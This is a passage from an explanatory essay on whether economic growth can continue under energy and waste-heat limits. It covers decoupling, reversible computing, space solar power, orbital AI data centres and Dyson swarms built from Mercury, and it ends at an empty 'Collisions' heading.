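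GDP might not measure such improvements well. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by what people spend on each (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). In one of Trammell's examples, food output grows by 5% a year and someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1%. People gradually spend most of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%, although everyone is better off than they would be without the music. So slow GDP growth on a fixed energy supply would not prove that life had stopped improving.

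### Has any economy grown without using more energy?

The world economy has not done so for long. Abbot and Malani start from the fact that total energy use equals population, times income per person, times the energy needed for each dollar of income. The growth rate of energy use is therefore

population growth + income growth − growth in output per unit of energy

From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew by 2.07% a year, which is population growth (1.54%) plus growth in income per person (1.73%) minus the improvement in energy efficiency (1.20%). If the population stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, income per person could rise by 1.2% a year without any more energy. Between 2015 and 2025, world GDP grew by roughly a third and energy supply by 15%, so decoupling was still only relative, meaning that energy use grew more slowly than GDP but still grew.

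Some rich countries have achieved absolute decoupling, according to their own national statistics. Germany used about 30% less primary energy in 2024 than in 1990, while its GDP rose by about half. Part of this fall is due only to how statisticians count primary energy from wind and solar power.

Moving factories abroad also lowers a country's recorded resource use. Cato Unbound's *Degrowth, Not Efficiency, Is What Matters* (2021) gives the iPhone as an example. Apple's profits count towards American GDP, but most of the resources used to make the phone count as China's. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland which found that much of the country's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad.

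Lukas Hardt and colleagues examined energy use by British industry and services between 1997 and 2013. The largest energy savings came from using less energy per unit of output, and the second largest came from moving production abroad. The decoupling of economic growth from energy use in Britain was therefore partly real, but it had almost stopped by 2009.

World energy use needs no correction for trade, and it has kept rising. A 2020 review of 835 decoupling studies by Helmut Haberl and colleagues found that GDP has often grown faster than primary energy, but not faster than useful exergy. Exergy is the part of energy that can do work, and useful exergy is what remains after machines have converted it into motion, heat or light. *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?* (Furse, 2025) reviews research that uses this measure to study how economies depend on physical laws. If most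 past decoupling came from better conversion, decoupling will end when machines approach their limits. But Hardt's team found that better conversion explained only a third of the energy Britain saved by using less per unit of output. The rest came from getting more value out of each unit of useful exergy.

*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* fits a curve to world data from 1960 to 2015, in which GDP rises with energy use to the power of 1.48. On this curve, doubling energy use multiplies GDP by 2.8. The paper extends the curve for centuries and finds that GDP could reach between 1.3 and 7,000 times its 2017 level, depending mainly on whether fusion or solar power from space becomes available. But on this curve GDP can't grow unless energy use does. The paper assumes that absolute decoupling, in which GDP grows without a rise in energy use, won't happen, and acknowledges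 that its results wouldn't hold if it did.

### Rebound

Researchers measure the rebound effect as the share of the expected energy saving that people lose by using more energy services. If better boilers are expected to save 100 units of gas but save only 60, the rebound is 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, which economists call backfire.

Lighting is an extreme case. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson calculated that artificial light in Britain cost less than 1/3,000 as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used 6,500 times more of it. Jarvis and King (2023) note that rebound seems to be larger over longer periods and across larger economies, because cheaper energy services help the whole economy grow. They also note that most of the economic models behind climate scenarios are built on the assumption that rebound is small.

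Rebound would not stop growth under a fixed energy limit. People could use the energy that efficiency saves to produce something else, which would add to GDP without raising total energy use.

### Computation

Computing has far more room to improve than engines or lamps, so it is the hardest case for Murphy's argument. If people spent more of their lives in virtual worlds, the economy could grow with little extra transport or manufacturing. In UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, Murphy replies that virtual worlds need physical computers, which use energy. In the dinner conversation, he compares a 5-megawatt supercomputer with a human body, which uses about 1/50,000 as much power. But by 2025 the most efficient supercomputers did about thirty times as many calculations per joule as the best machines of 2012.

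In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb heat.

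Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use, draws about 1,000 watts and does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. If a calculation erases about 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the Landauer minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 150,000 times less. Closing that gap would let computing grow by 2% a year for 600 years on a fixed energy supply. But AI chips have recently become about 40% more efficient each year, and at that pace they would reach the minimum in 35 years.

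*Explosive growth from AI automation* counts Landauer's limit among the physical limits too distant to matter this century, but ordinary chips will probably stop improving before they reach it. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that these chips could become only about 200 times more efficient than those then in use, because they also lose energy in their wires and through leaking current. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that would take about 16 years.

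Reversible computing could go below Landauer's minimum per calculation. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. It keeps them until it has copied out the answer, then runs the steps backwards to clear its memory. In the designs that engineers are developing, each step loses less energy the more slowly it runs. The total amount of computing is then proportional to

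√(power × hardware)

Reversible computers, like ships, use less energy for the same work when they run slowly, so computing could grow on fixed power. But 1,000 times as much computing would take a million times as much hardware, with each piece running at a thousandth of the speed. Building the hardware would take energy, and the computers would still use some to erase errors and old results. Reversible computing could therefore greatly extend growth in computing, but probably not for ever. Extra computing might also become less and less valuable to people.

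### Growth models with waste heat

In the growth model by Curtis and Lugauer, warming from waste heat reduces both output and technological progress. "Heat-saving technology" offsets this by lowering the heat released per unit of output. The term covers anything that could lower it, from better machines to production in space.

Output per person would grow by 1.9% a year without damage from heat, but the damage eventually slows growth to the rate at which heat-saving technology improves. Curtis and Lugauer set this rate at 0.4% a year based on recent trends, but Abbot and Malani's data suggest it is about three times higher.

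In the main simulation, heat reduces output by 19% in 2200, 67% in 2300 and 98% in 2500, compared with an economy that suffers no damage. These dates are too early because the model overstates today's waste heat. If energy use grew by 1.5% a year, as the simulation assumes at first, waste heat would not cause 1 K of warming until about 2320.

Even a 98% loss would not make people poor by today's standards. By 2500, an economy growing at 1.9% a year would be about 8,000 times its present size, and 2% of that is more than 150 times present output. Curtis and Lugauer also assume that people never change how much they save or invest, though they acknowledge that if heat were about to stop growth, people would have strong reasons to invest in preventing that.

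Abbot and Malani's main model links productivity to population, because more people produce more inventions. Depending on the assumptions, waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never stops it. In a simpler calculation, they keep the population constant and let incomes and efficiency grow at their rates since 1965. Energy use then grows by 0.53% a year, and they estimate that it would reach the heat limit in 1,500 to 2,000 years, although their formula gives 1,300 to 1,400 years.

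In both papers, growth can last a long time or continue without limit only if output per unit of energy or heat keeps improving for many centuries. Engines, lamps and buildings would probably stop becoming more efficient within about 200 years. After that, the value of what people produce would have to rise without an increase in physical work.

### Could growth last for thousands of years?

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a more general argument that does not depend on energy. He calculates that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years would make the economy 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky therefore expects growth to slow down, speed up until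 it reaches its limits, or end in a collapse.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one commenter objects that dividing GDP by the number of atoms is a poor guide to what is possible. Jeff Bezos's fortune is about $3 billion per organ, but nobody would use that figure to judge how rich he could become. Karnofsky agrees that the GDP-per-atom comparison is an aid to intuition rather than a proof.

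Another commenter proposes a better limit, the Bekenstein bound, which is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For the Earth it is about 10⁷⁵ bits. If the economy now used a single bit and its information grew by 2% a year, it would reach the Earth's bound in about 8,700 years and the whole galaxy's in 12,400 years. These limits are more precise than a count of atoms, but they apply to information, and value might grow faster than information.

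Karnofsky considers that possibility in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines a person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is worth today's annual world output. By his calculation, 2% growth would pass that level in about 9,150 years. He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but with the correct number, growth would pass it only about 120 years sooner. Karnofsky accepts that people might one day value some experience that highly, but sees no reason to expect a trend only a few centuries old to continue until they do.

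In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that physics sets a finite limit on value, even when value is defined much more broadly than economic output, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. If they are right, no economy can grow at a steady percentage rate for ever. But their limit is thousands of years away, so it is not evidence for Murphy's much earlier date, which depends on how well other things can replace energy.

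## Would collecting and using energy in space lift the ceiling?

Collecting energy in space would greatly raise the supply ceiling, because almost all of the Sun's light misses Earth. If people sent that power down to the ground, it would still turn into heat there, so it would do much less to raise the heat ceiling. Only energy used well away from Earth avoids that limit. Several companies now plan to run AI chips on sunlight in orbit, but their main reasons are shortages of power and permits on the ground, which have little to do with the limits of the planet.

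### Where the heat goes

A planet of radius R at a distance D from its star intercepts this share of the star's light:

πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)²

For Earth, R is 6,371 kilometres and D is 149.6 million kilometres, so the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the same share. A disc of collectors centred on Earth and reaching only as far as the orbit of television satellites, 36,000 kilometres up, would intercept 44 times as much sunlight as Earth does.

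The effect on the planet's temperature depends on where people use this energy. Suppose they want 1,000 terawatts of electricity, nearly 50 times the power they now use in all forms. The table gives the heat that would reach Earth and the resulting warming, calculated from the simple energy balance.

| Source and place of use | Heat reaching Earth per watt of electricity | Total heat (terawatts) | Warming |
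|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants on the ground | 3 watts | 3,000 | 1.8 K |
| Black solar panels on the ground | 1.5 watts | 1,500 | 0.9 K |
| Beamed down from high orbit | 1.2 watts | 1,200 | 0.7 K |
| Used in low orbit, above the line between day and night | 0.9 watts | 900 | 0.5 K |
| Used in high orbit | 0.02 watts | 20 | 0.01 K |

Beamed power heats the Earth less than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity, because the solar cells and transmitters lose most of their energy as heat in space. Only the useful electricity and the receiving station's losses add heat on the ground. A civilisation that switched from nuclear to beamed power could use 2.5 times as much electricity at the same temperature, which would allow 46 more years of growth at 2% a year.

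A surprisingly large share of the heat from satellites in low orbit reaches Earth. A satellite radiates all the sunlight it absorbs, including the part its cells fail to convert, so it sheds about four watts of heat for each watt of electricity. At an altitude of 700 to 1,000 kilometres, Earth fills much of the satellite's field of view, and about a fifth of that heat falls on the planet. Satellites that pass between Earth and the Sun offset some of this by casting shade. But moving energy use into low orbit does not by itself remove the heat ceiling, so the collectors have to be much further away.

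### How a space power station works

The usual design has four steps:

1. **Collection.** The station sits 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where it circles Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. It receives 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre almost without a break, five to nine times the average on the ground.
2. **Conversion.** Solar cells turn about a third of the light into electricity, and transmitters turn about three-quarters of the electricity into microwaves.
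3. **Transmission.** Thousands of small antennas send the microwaves in step with one another, which forms a narrow beam that operators can steer without moving parts. About 90% of it lands on the receiver.
4. **Reception.** A field of antennas and rectifiers on the ground turns about 85% of the microwaves it catches back into electricity.

Multiplying these rough figures (0.33 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.85) gives an efficiency of 19% from sunlight to the grid. In practice, losses in mirrors and wiring lower the result.

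A space power station can't start small, because every beam spreads. If the wavelength is λ and the distance is L, the widths of the transmitter and receiver are related by

receiver width ≈ 2.44 × λ × L / transmitter width

At a wavelength of 5.2 centimetres, a microwave transmitter one kilometre wide needs a receiver about 4.5 kilometres wide, while a ten-metre transmitter would need one 450 kilometres wide. If the station with the one-kilometre transmitter delivered 2 gigawatts, its receiver would yield about 125 watts per square metre, two or three times as much as solar panels on the same land in a sunny country. Lasers make a much smaller spot because their wavelength is much shorter, but clouds block them, and a powerful laser in orbit could be used as a weapon.

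In *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024), NASA estimated the cost of two designs for solar power stations in orbit. The first uses a swarm of mirrors to direct sunlight onto solar cells. It would collect light over 11.5 square kilometres, weigh 5,900 tonnes and deliver 2 gigawatts, or 13% of the sunlight it collected. NASA assumed that each 100-tonne load would need about a dozen refuelling flights to reach high orbit and that operators would replace the hardware every ten years, so a thirty-year project would take about 2,300 launches. Electricity would cost 61 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2 to 5 cents from the ground sources in the study. The second design uses flat panels that face the Sun only part of the time. It would weigh 10,000 tonnes, and its electricity would cost $1.59 per kilowatt-hour.

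Launches account for about 70% of these costs, so the result depends heavily on launch prices. NASA's estimate for the first design fell to a few cents when the study assumed cheaper launches, efficient electric engines for the trip to high orbit and longer-lasting hardware. But the study was optimistic about mass. The station would deliver about 340 watts to the grid per kilogram, while the newest solar arrays on the International Space Station produce less than 100 watts per kilogram before any transmission losses.

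The consultancy Frazer-Nash gave the European Space Agency (ESA) a more favourable estimate in 2022, comparing a fleet of stations with other ways of supplying Europe. It put the benefits up to 2070 at €601 billion and the costs at €418 billion. The result depends on what Europe would otherwise pay for low-carbon power, and solar panels and batteries have become cheaper since then.

Flight tests are still far below this scale. In 2020 the US Naval Research Laboratory flew a panel about 30 centimetres wide that converted sunlight into microwaves but did not transmit them. In 2023 a satellite from the California Institute of Technology lit two small lamps about 30 centimetres from its transmitter, and later sent a beam that a receiver on the university's roof could detect. These tests showed that the hardware survives in space and can steer a beam. The most power anyone has beamed over a kilometre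 or more was about 30 kilowatts, in a 1975 test on the ground in California.

### Power and cooling for computers in orbit

A satellite that uses its electricity on board doesn't need a microwave beam or a receiving station to deliver power to the ground. Computing is well suited to this because its output is data, which can be sent down by laser or radio.

Most designs use a low orbit that follows the line between day and night, where a satellite is almost always in sunlight. Only about half of the satellites in SpaceX's plan would fly there. Its reply to critics of its application, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), gives a sample layout with 498,740 satellites in such orbits and 499,500 in orbits tilted at about 30 degrees to the equator. The tilted orbits pass through Earth's shadow on every circuit, for up to a third of the time, so those satellites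 would need batteries or have to stop working there.

Cooling is the most common engineering objection. SpaceX lists it as an advantage of orbit, while SatNews' *Why the Road to the Orbital Cloud Data Center Runs Through a SmallSat* (2026) calls space "an insulator, not a coolant". SatNews is right that a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at temperature T that radiates from both sides sheds

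2 × (εσT⁴ − q)

watts per square metre. Here ε is the panel's efficiency as a radiator, about 0.9, and σ is the same constant as in the calculation for Earth. The heat that each side absorbs from its surroundings is q, which is about 60 watts per square metre for a panel in low orbit turned edge-on to the Sun.

The table applies this to a satellite that uses 120 kilowatts, about as much as one dense rack of AI servers and roughly in line with SpaceX's AI1 design. Reaching a terawatt would take 8.3 million of these satellites.

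| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel for 120 kilowatts | Panels for 1 terawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 710 watts | 170 m² | 1,400 km² |
| 57 °C | 1,090 watts | 110 m² | 920 km² |
| 77 °C | 1,410 watts | 85 m² | 710 km² |

Warmer radiators can be much smaller because the heat they shed grows with the fourth power of temperature. AI chips can run at about 80 °C, but the coolant has to be cooler than the chips, so the middle row is the most realistic.

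The solar cells need more area than the radiators. At an efficiency of 22% they produce about 300 watts per square metre, so a 120-kilowatt satellite needs 400 square metres of them and a terawatt needs 3,300 square kilometres. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the width of SpaceX's satellites as 70 to 75 metres. This fits the estimate, since a wing 70 metres long and 6 metres wide has an area of 420 square metres.

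These radiator areas are ideal figures, and real systems have shed less heat per square metre. The main radiators of the International Space Station shed 70 kilowatts from about 460 square metres of panel, or about 150 watts per square metre. At that rate, a 120-kilowatt satellite would need 800 square metres, twice the area of its solar cells. The station's coolant is only a few degrees above freezing, and its engineers allowed for spare capacity, so satellites designed for hot chips should shed much more heat per square metre. Cooling is therefore physically possible, and the constraints are mass and cost.

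### Radiation, repair and data links

Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can flip bits in a computer's memory and slowly damage its circuits. In a 2025 paper on Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for AI computing in orbit, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Travis Beals and colleagues reported firing protons at one of the company's AI chips. The chip's memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose they expected over five years in a shielded satellite, and no chip failed permanently from the total dose tested. These results are encouraging for missions of about five years, though occasional errors would still disturb long calculations.

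Broken parts may be a harder problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. Technicians on the ground can restart or replace a faulty chip. If every such fault were permanent, nearly two-fifths of the chips in a satellite would be dead after five years. Many faults clear after a restart, so the true loss would be smaller. SpaceX says its satellites would have "minimal ongoing operational or maintenance needs" (quoted in Zlatev, 2026, *SpaceX files to form Orbital Data Center with satellites in cluttered orbit*), but in practice this means that nobody could repair them.

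The data links needed depend on the task. A chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text, which a satellite can easily send down. SpaceX plans to pass data by laser to its Starlink internet satellites, which already have links to the ground. Training a large model is much harder, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Google proposes flying 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across, so that short laser links between neighbours can carry enough data. Its engineers have sent 1.6 terabits a second over such a link in a laboratory, but nobody has flown a formation of this size. SatNews adds that customers with huge datasets would first have to get them into orbit. Running trained models is therefore the more promising early use.

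### The cost of getting there

SpaceX calculates in its application that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. Converge Digest explains that kilowatts per tonne is the important measure because the mass has to include solar cells, radiators, engines and structure as well as chips. It also notes that SpaceX does not say in the filing which processors the satellites would carry. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.2 tonnes. Solar arrays like the newest ones on the space station would take up all of that mass by themselves, so SpaceX needs much lighter ones.

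Free sunlight also saves only a small share of a data centre's cost. An AI data centre on the ground costs about $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40,000 per kilowatt, and most of that pays for chips, which an orbital centre needs too. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt of constant power costs $700 a year, or $3,500 over five years. That makes electricity about 8% of the five-year total. A kilowatt of orbital computing weighs 10 kilograms by SpaceX's figure, so launch would have to cost less than $350 per kilogram for the electricity savings alone to cover it. Launches now cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram or more. Google's paper estimated that orbital power could compete at about $200 per kilogram, and that launch prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s.

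Starcloud, an American start-up then called Lumen Orbit, made a far more optimistic comparison in a 2024 white paper. It estimated that ten years of power and cooling for a 40-megawatt data centre would cost $167 million on land and $8.2 million in orbit. But it assumed a launch price of $30 per kilogram, and at $1,500 per kilogram the launch alone would cost $250 million.

SpaceX is relying on Starship, a large reusable rocket that is still in development. The company has said it expects orbit to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. It aims for hourly flights carrying 200 tonnes each, which would lift 1.75 million tonnes a year, enough for 175 gigawatts. SpaceX also believes it could add a terawatt a year, which would take 50,000 flights, or one every ten and a half minutes.

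The energy used by the rockets is a minor obstacle. A Starship flight burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane, which comes to 250 million joules per kilogram of cargo. Satellites producing 100 watts per kilogram would generate that much energy in about a month.

### What has flown by December 2026

Two small satellites have carried powerful AI chips into orbit. Starcloud's, launched in November 2025, ran and trained small language models on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centres. Google's prototype, built with the imaging company Planet, was launched on 1 October 2026 with four AI chips (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google wants to test how well the chips withstand the stress of launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. Neither satellite tests whether large-scale computing in orbit would be affordable.

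| Project | Status in December 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's first satellite | Flown | 1 chip |
| Google's Suncatcher prototype | Flown | 4 chips |
| SpaceX's Starmind | Conditional US licence, no satellite launched | Up to 1 million satellites |
| Orbital's network | Application filed | Up to 100,000 satellites, 10 gigawatts |

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for a system of orbital data centres. It called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). At 120 kilowatts each, a million satellites would produce 120 gigawatts, which would raise humanity's power use by 0.6%. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and the Sun's output is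 3 × 10¹⁵ times those 120 gigawatts. The network's output would have to double more than 51 times to reach that level.

On 25 November the FCC approved most of the application, under the name Starmind. It limited the satellites to altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, although SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX had also asked to be exempt from the usual rule that operators deploy half of a network within six years and all of it within nine. The FCC instead set a slower schedule, which EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026) gives as one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full number by 2040.

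The first deadline is easy to meet, but the later ones are extremely demanding. Between 2038 and 2040, SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) cites an ESA count of 16,910 satellites in orbit in early 2026. Amazon, which competes with SpaceX in satellite internet, told the FCC that the network would take centuries to build. It called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). At about 3,000 satellites a year, roughly what SpaceX launched in 2025, a million would take more than 300 years. If each lasted five years, no more than about 15,000 would be in orbit at once. Amazon is in effect doubting that Starship will work as planned.

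Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has guessed that the first Starmind computers could launch in the third quarter of 2027. Google's next large step is a dedicated launch on a heavy Blue Origin rocket in 2029. Starcloud has signed a contract to fit Starlink laser terminals to its next satellites, according to Converge Digest's *Orbital Data Centers*.

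Collisions and disposal also limit how many satellites low orbit can hold. Satellites move, so the collision risk depends on how often their paths cross. SpaceX argues that its network would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres, but that figure doesn't measure how often paths cross. In the sample layout, some rings each hold 11,131 satellites, which would follow one another about 4 kilometres apart at 7.5 kilometres a second.

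Old satellites also need to be disposed of. If a million satellites weighed 1.2 tonnes each and lasted five years, 240,000 tonnes a year would burn up in the atmosphere, more than ten times the natural fall of meteoric dust. SpaceX says it will deploy its satellites in phases and monitor the effects on the atmosphere. It also asked to leave some satellites in higher "graveyard" orbits, but the FCC postponed a decision because the company had given too little detail.

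### Two reasons for going to space

The near-term reason is delay on the ground. Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026) describes lawsuits, land disputes and shortages of grid capacity that hold up new data centres. A company that expects large earnings from AI might pay extra to get computing sooner. This argument holds even if electricity in orbit isn't cheaper, but only if launches, satellite factories and licences are available faster than power lines. It would be weaker if governments sped up grid connections or companies built their own power plants.

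This reason does not depend on planetary limits. The world's data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. A complete Starmind would provide 120 gigawatts, close to what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Solar panels on about 0.003% of the world's land could supply as much, although data centres would also need batteries or other power at night. If world energy use kept growing at the past decade's rate of 1.4% a year, waste heat would take more than 300 years to warm the planet by 1 K.

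The argument for leaving the planet is stronger over centuries, but satellites launched from Earth could support only limited growth. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, satellites running 1,000 terawatts of computing would weigh 10 billion tonnes, about five times the steel the world makes in a year. If they lasted five years, replacing them would take a Starship launch every three seconds. Growth on that scale would require factories in space using material from the Moon or asteroids, and eventually perhaps a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors around the Sun.

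Even if computers moved off the planet, heating, transport, farming and much of industry would still release heat on Earth, because they serve people where they live. If those uses levelled off while computing grew in distant orbits, total energy use could pass the heat ceiling without making the planet too hot. But if they kept growing by 2% a year, Earth would reach 6 K of warming in about 315 years, however much energy people used elsewhere.

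## How far could the Sun and other stars carry growth?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 18 trillion times the power people use now. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,540 years. Other stars could supply more, but nobody can travel faster than light, so a civilisation could not reach new stars quickly enough to keep up that growth. It would have to end about 550 years after energy use matched the Sun's output, while the civilisation was still within 150 light years of the Sun.

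### Dyson's argument

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson turned the idea of surrounding a star with collectors into a scientific proposal. His paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* suggested a way to look for intelligent life. Dyson assumed that any beings astronomers could detect had probably been industrial for millions of years, and that their numbers had grown until they ran short of energy or materials. He estimated those limits from our own solar system, where the accessible material is roughly the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and the accessible energy is the whole output of the Sun.

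He gave three reasons why a civilisation could use resources on this scale:

1. Growth of 1% a year would multiply population and industry by a million million in about 3,000 years.
2. Taking Jupiter apart would require about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in 800 years.
3. At twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would make a layer 2 to 3 metres thick around it, enough to live on and to hold the machinery.

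Dyson's second figure doesn't fit well with the first. If a civilisation's energy use grew by 1% a year until it matched the Sun's output, its total use by then would equal what the Sun gives off in 100 years, an eighth of the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter. Much thinner collectors would avoid this problem, but they would not provide the living space Dyson had in mind.

The argument depends most on its assumption about population. Dyson expected "Malthusian pressures" to push any intelligent species to use everything it could reach, but the United Nations expects the human population to stop growing this century. Dyson also wrote that he was describing what may have happened elsewhere, not predicting our own future.

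### Why a swarm and not a shell?

In a letter later that year, Dyson explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects, each in its own orbit. Many readers had imagined a solid shell, which he called "mechanically impossible". In *Dyson Spheres*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) explains why a shell would fail. The Sun's gravitational pulls on the different parts of a perfect shell cancel out, even when the shell is off centre, and so does the pressure of sunlight. Nothing would hold the shell in place, so a small push would set it drifting until it hit the Sun.

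A shell would also collapse under its own weight. If its density is ρ and its radius is R, the Sun's gravity compresses the material with a pressure of

GMρ / 2R

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. Making the shell thicker doesn't change the result. For iron at Earth's distance, the pressure is 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, more than a thousand times what strong steel can bear.

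McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found an exception to the drifting problem. When two bodies orbit each other, a rigid shell around the smaller one can stay in place under certain conditions. This could apply to some double stars, but not to the Sun, which is far heavier than any of its planets. The calculation also leaves out the strength of the shell's material.

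A swarm avoids both problems because each collector orbits the Sun as a planet does. It can also start small and supply energy for its own expansion. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* estimates that a swarm based around Mars could produce 18.35 terawatts, the world's total power use in 2019, within fifty years. That would be about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

### Taking Mercury apart

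*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how people could build a nearly complete swarm to power the launch of self-copying probes to other galaxies. The material would come from Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

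The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Their power would run machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where factories would turn it into mirrors and generators. These would beam power back to the planet, so the machines could launch more material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches Mercury as useful power
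- a tenth of that power goes into launching material
- half the material is suitable for collectors
- processing the material and placing the collectors in orbit takes five years

By a rough calculation, this feedback loop could complete a swarm in 30 years. Each square metre of collector receives 9,100 watts of sunlight, of which about 300 watts go into launching, or 48 billion joules over five years. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules, so this energy lifts 5,300 kilograms, and half of that mass makes about 680 square metres of new collectors. A complete swarm needs 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the first panels, so six five-year rounds of 680-fold growth would be enough.

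In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years. If each round multiplied the collectors only tenfold, the work would still take only about 85 years. The length of each round matters more, since six rounds would take 300 years if each took fifty years instead of five.

The scheme depends on complete automation. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate its energy and mass, and assume that mines, launchers and factories multiply as fast as the power supply. They also assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task, including building the factories, although no existing set of machines can copy itself.

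Heat is a more definite problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, points out that machines on Mercury would melt if they used so much power. Lifting the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers released as much heat on the surface as the energy they put into the material, removing most of the planet in four years would heat its surface to about 7,600 K, hotter than the Sun's surface. The table shows how long the work would take at lower temperatures, ignoring the planet's shrinking surface.

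| Surface temperature | Effect | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Most rock and iron still solid | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant materials melt | 50 years |

If the collectors weighed a hundredth as much, builders would need only a hundredth of Mercury, and lifting that material from the surface would take about a sixtieth of the energy. The asteroid belt could then supply the material instead. Its total mass of 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms would provide 57 grams for each square metre of the swarm, and spreading the work over thousands of asteroids would make overheating much less likely. The heat problem therefore rules out the 31-year timetable for Mercury but not a swarm.

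### What would happen to Earth?

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth in darkness. If people used all the power within the swarm, Earth would still receive about as much energy as it does now, but collectors at about 360 °C would emit it as infrared radiation, which plants can't use to grow. Builders could not leave a permanent gap for Earth, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. They would have to time the collectors' movements to keep sunlight reaching Earth.

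A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would send some of its own heat inwards. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied swarms made of silicon solar cells, which work poorly when hot, so they must be far from the Sun. A complete sphere large enough to keep the cells cool would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

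Peters proposes a partial swarm of solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass, and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. pv magazine reports that it would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance. Peters calculates that it would warm Earth by less than 3 K. But by the simple energy balance used earlier, panels that radiated equally from both sides would warm Earth by about 8 K. To keep the warming below 3 K, the panels would have to radiate at least four-fifths of their heat outwards.

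### Collisions

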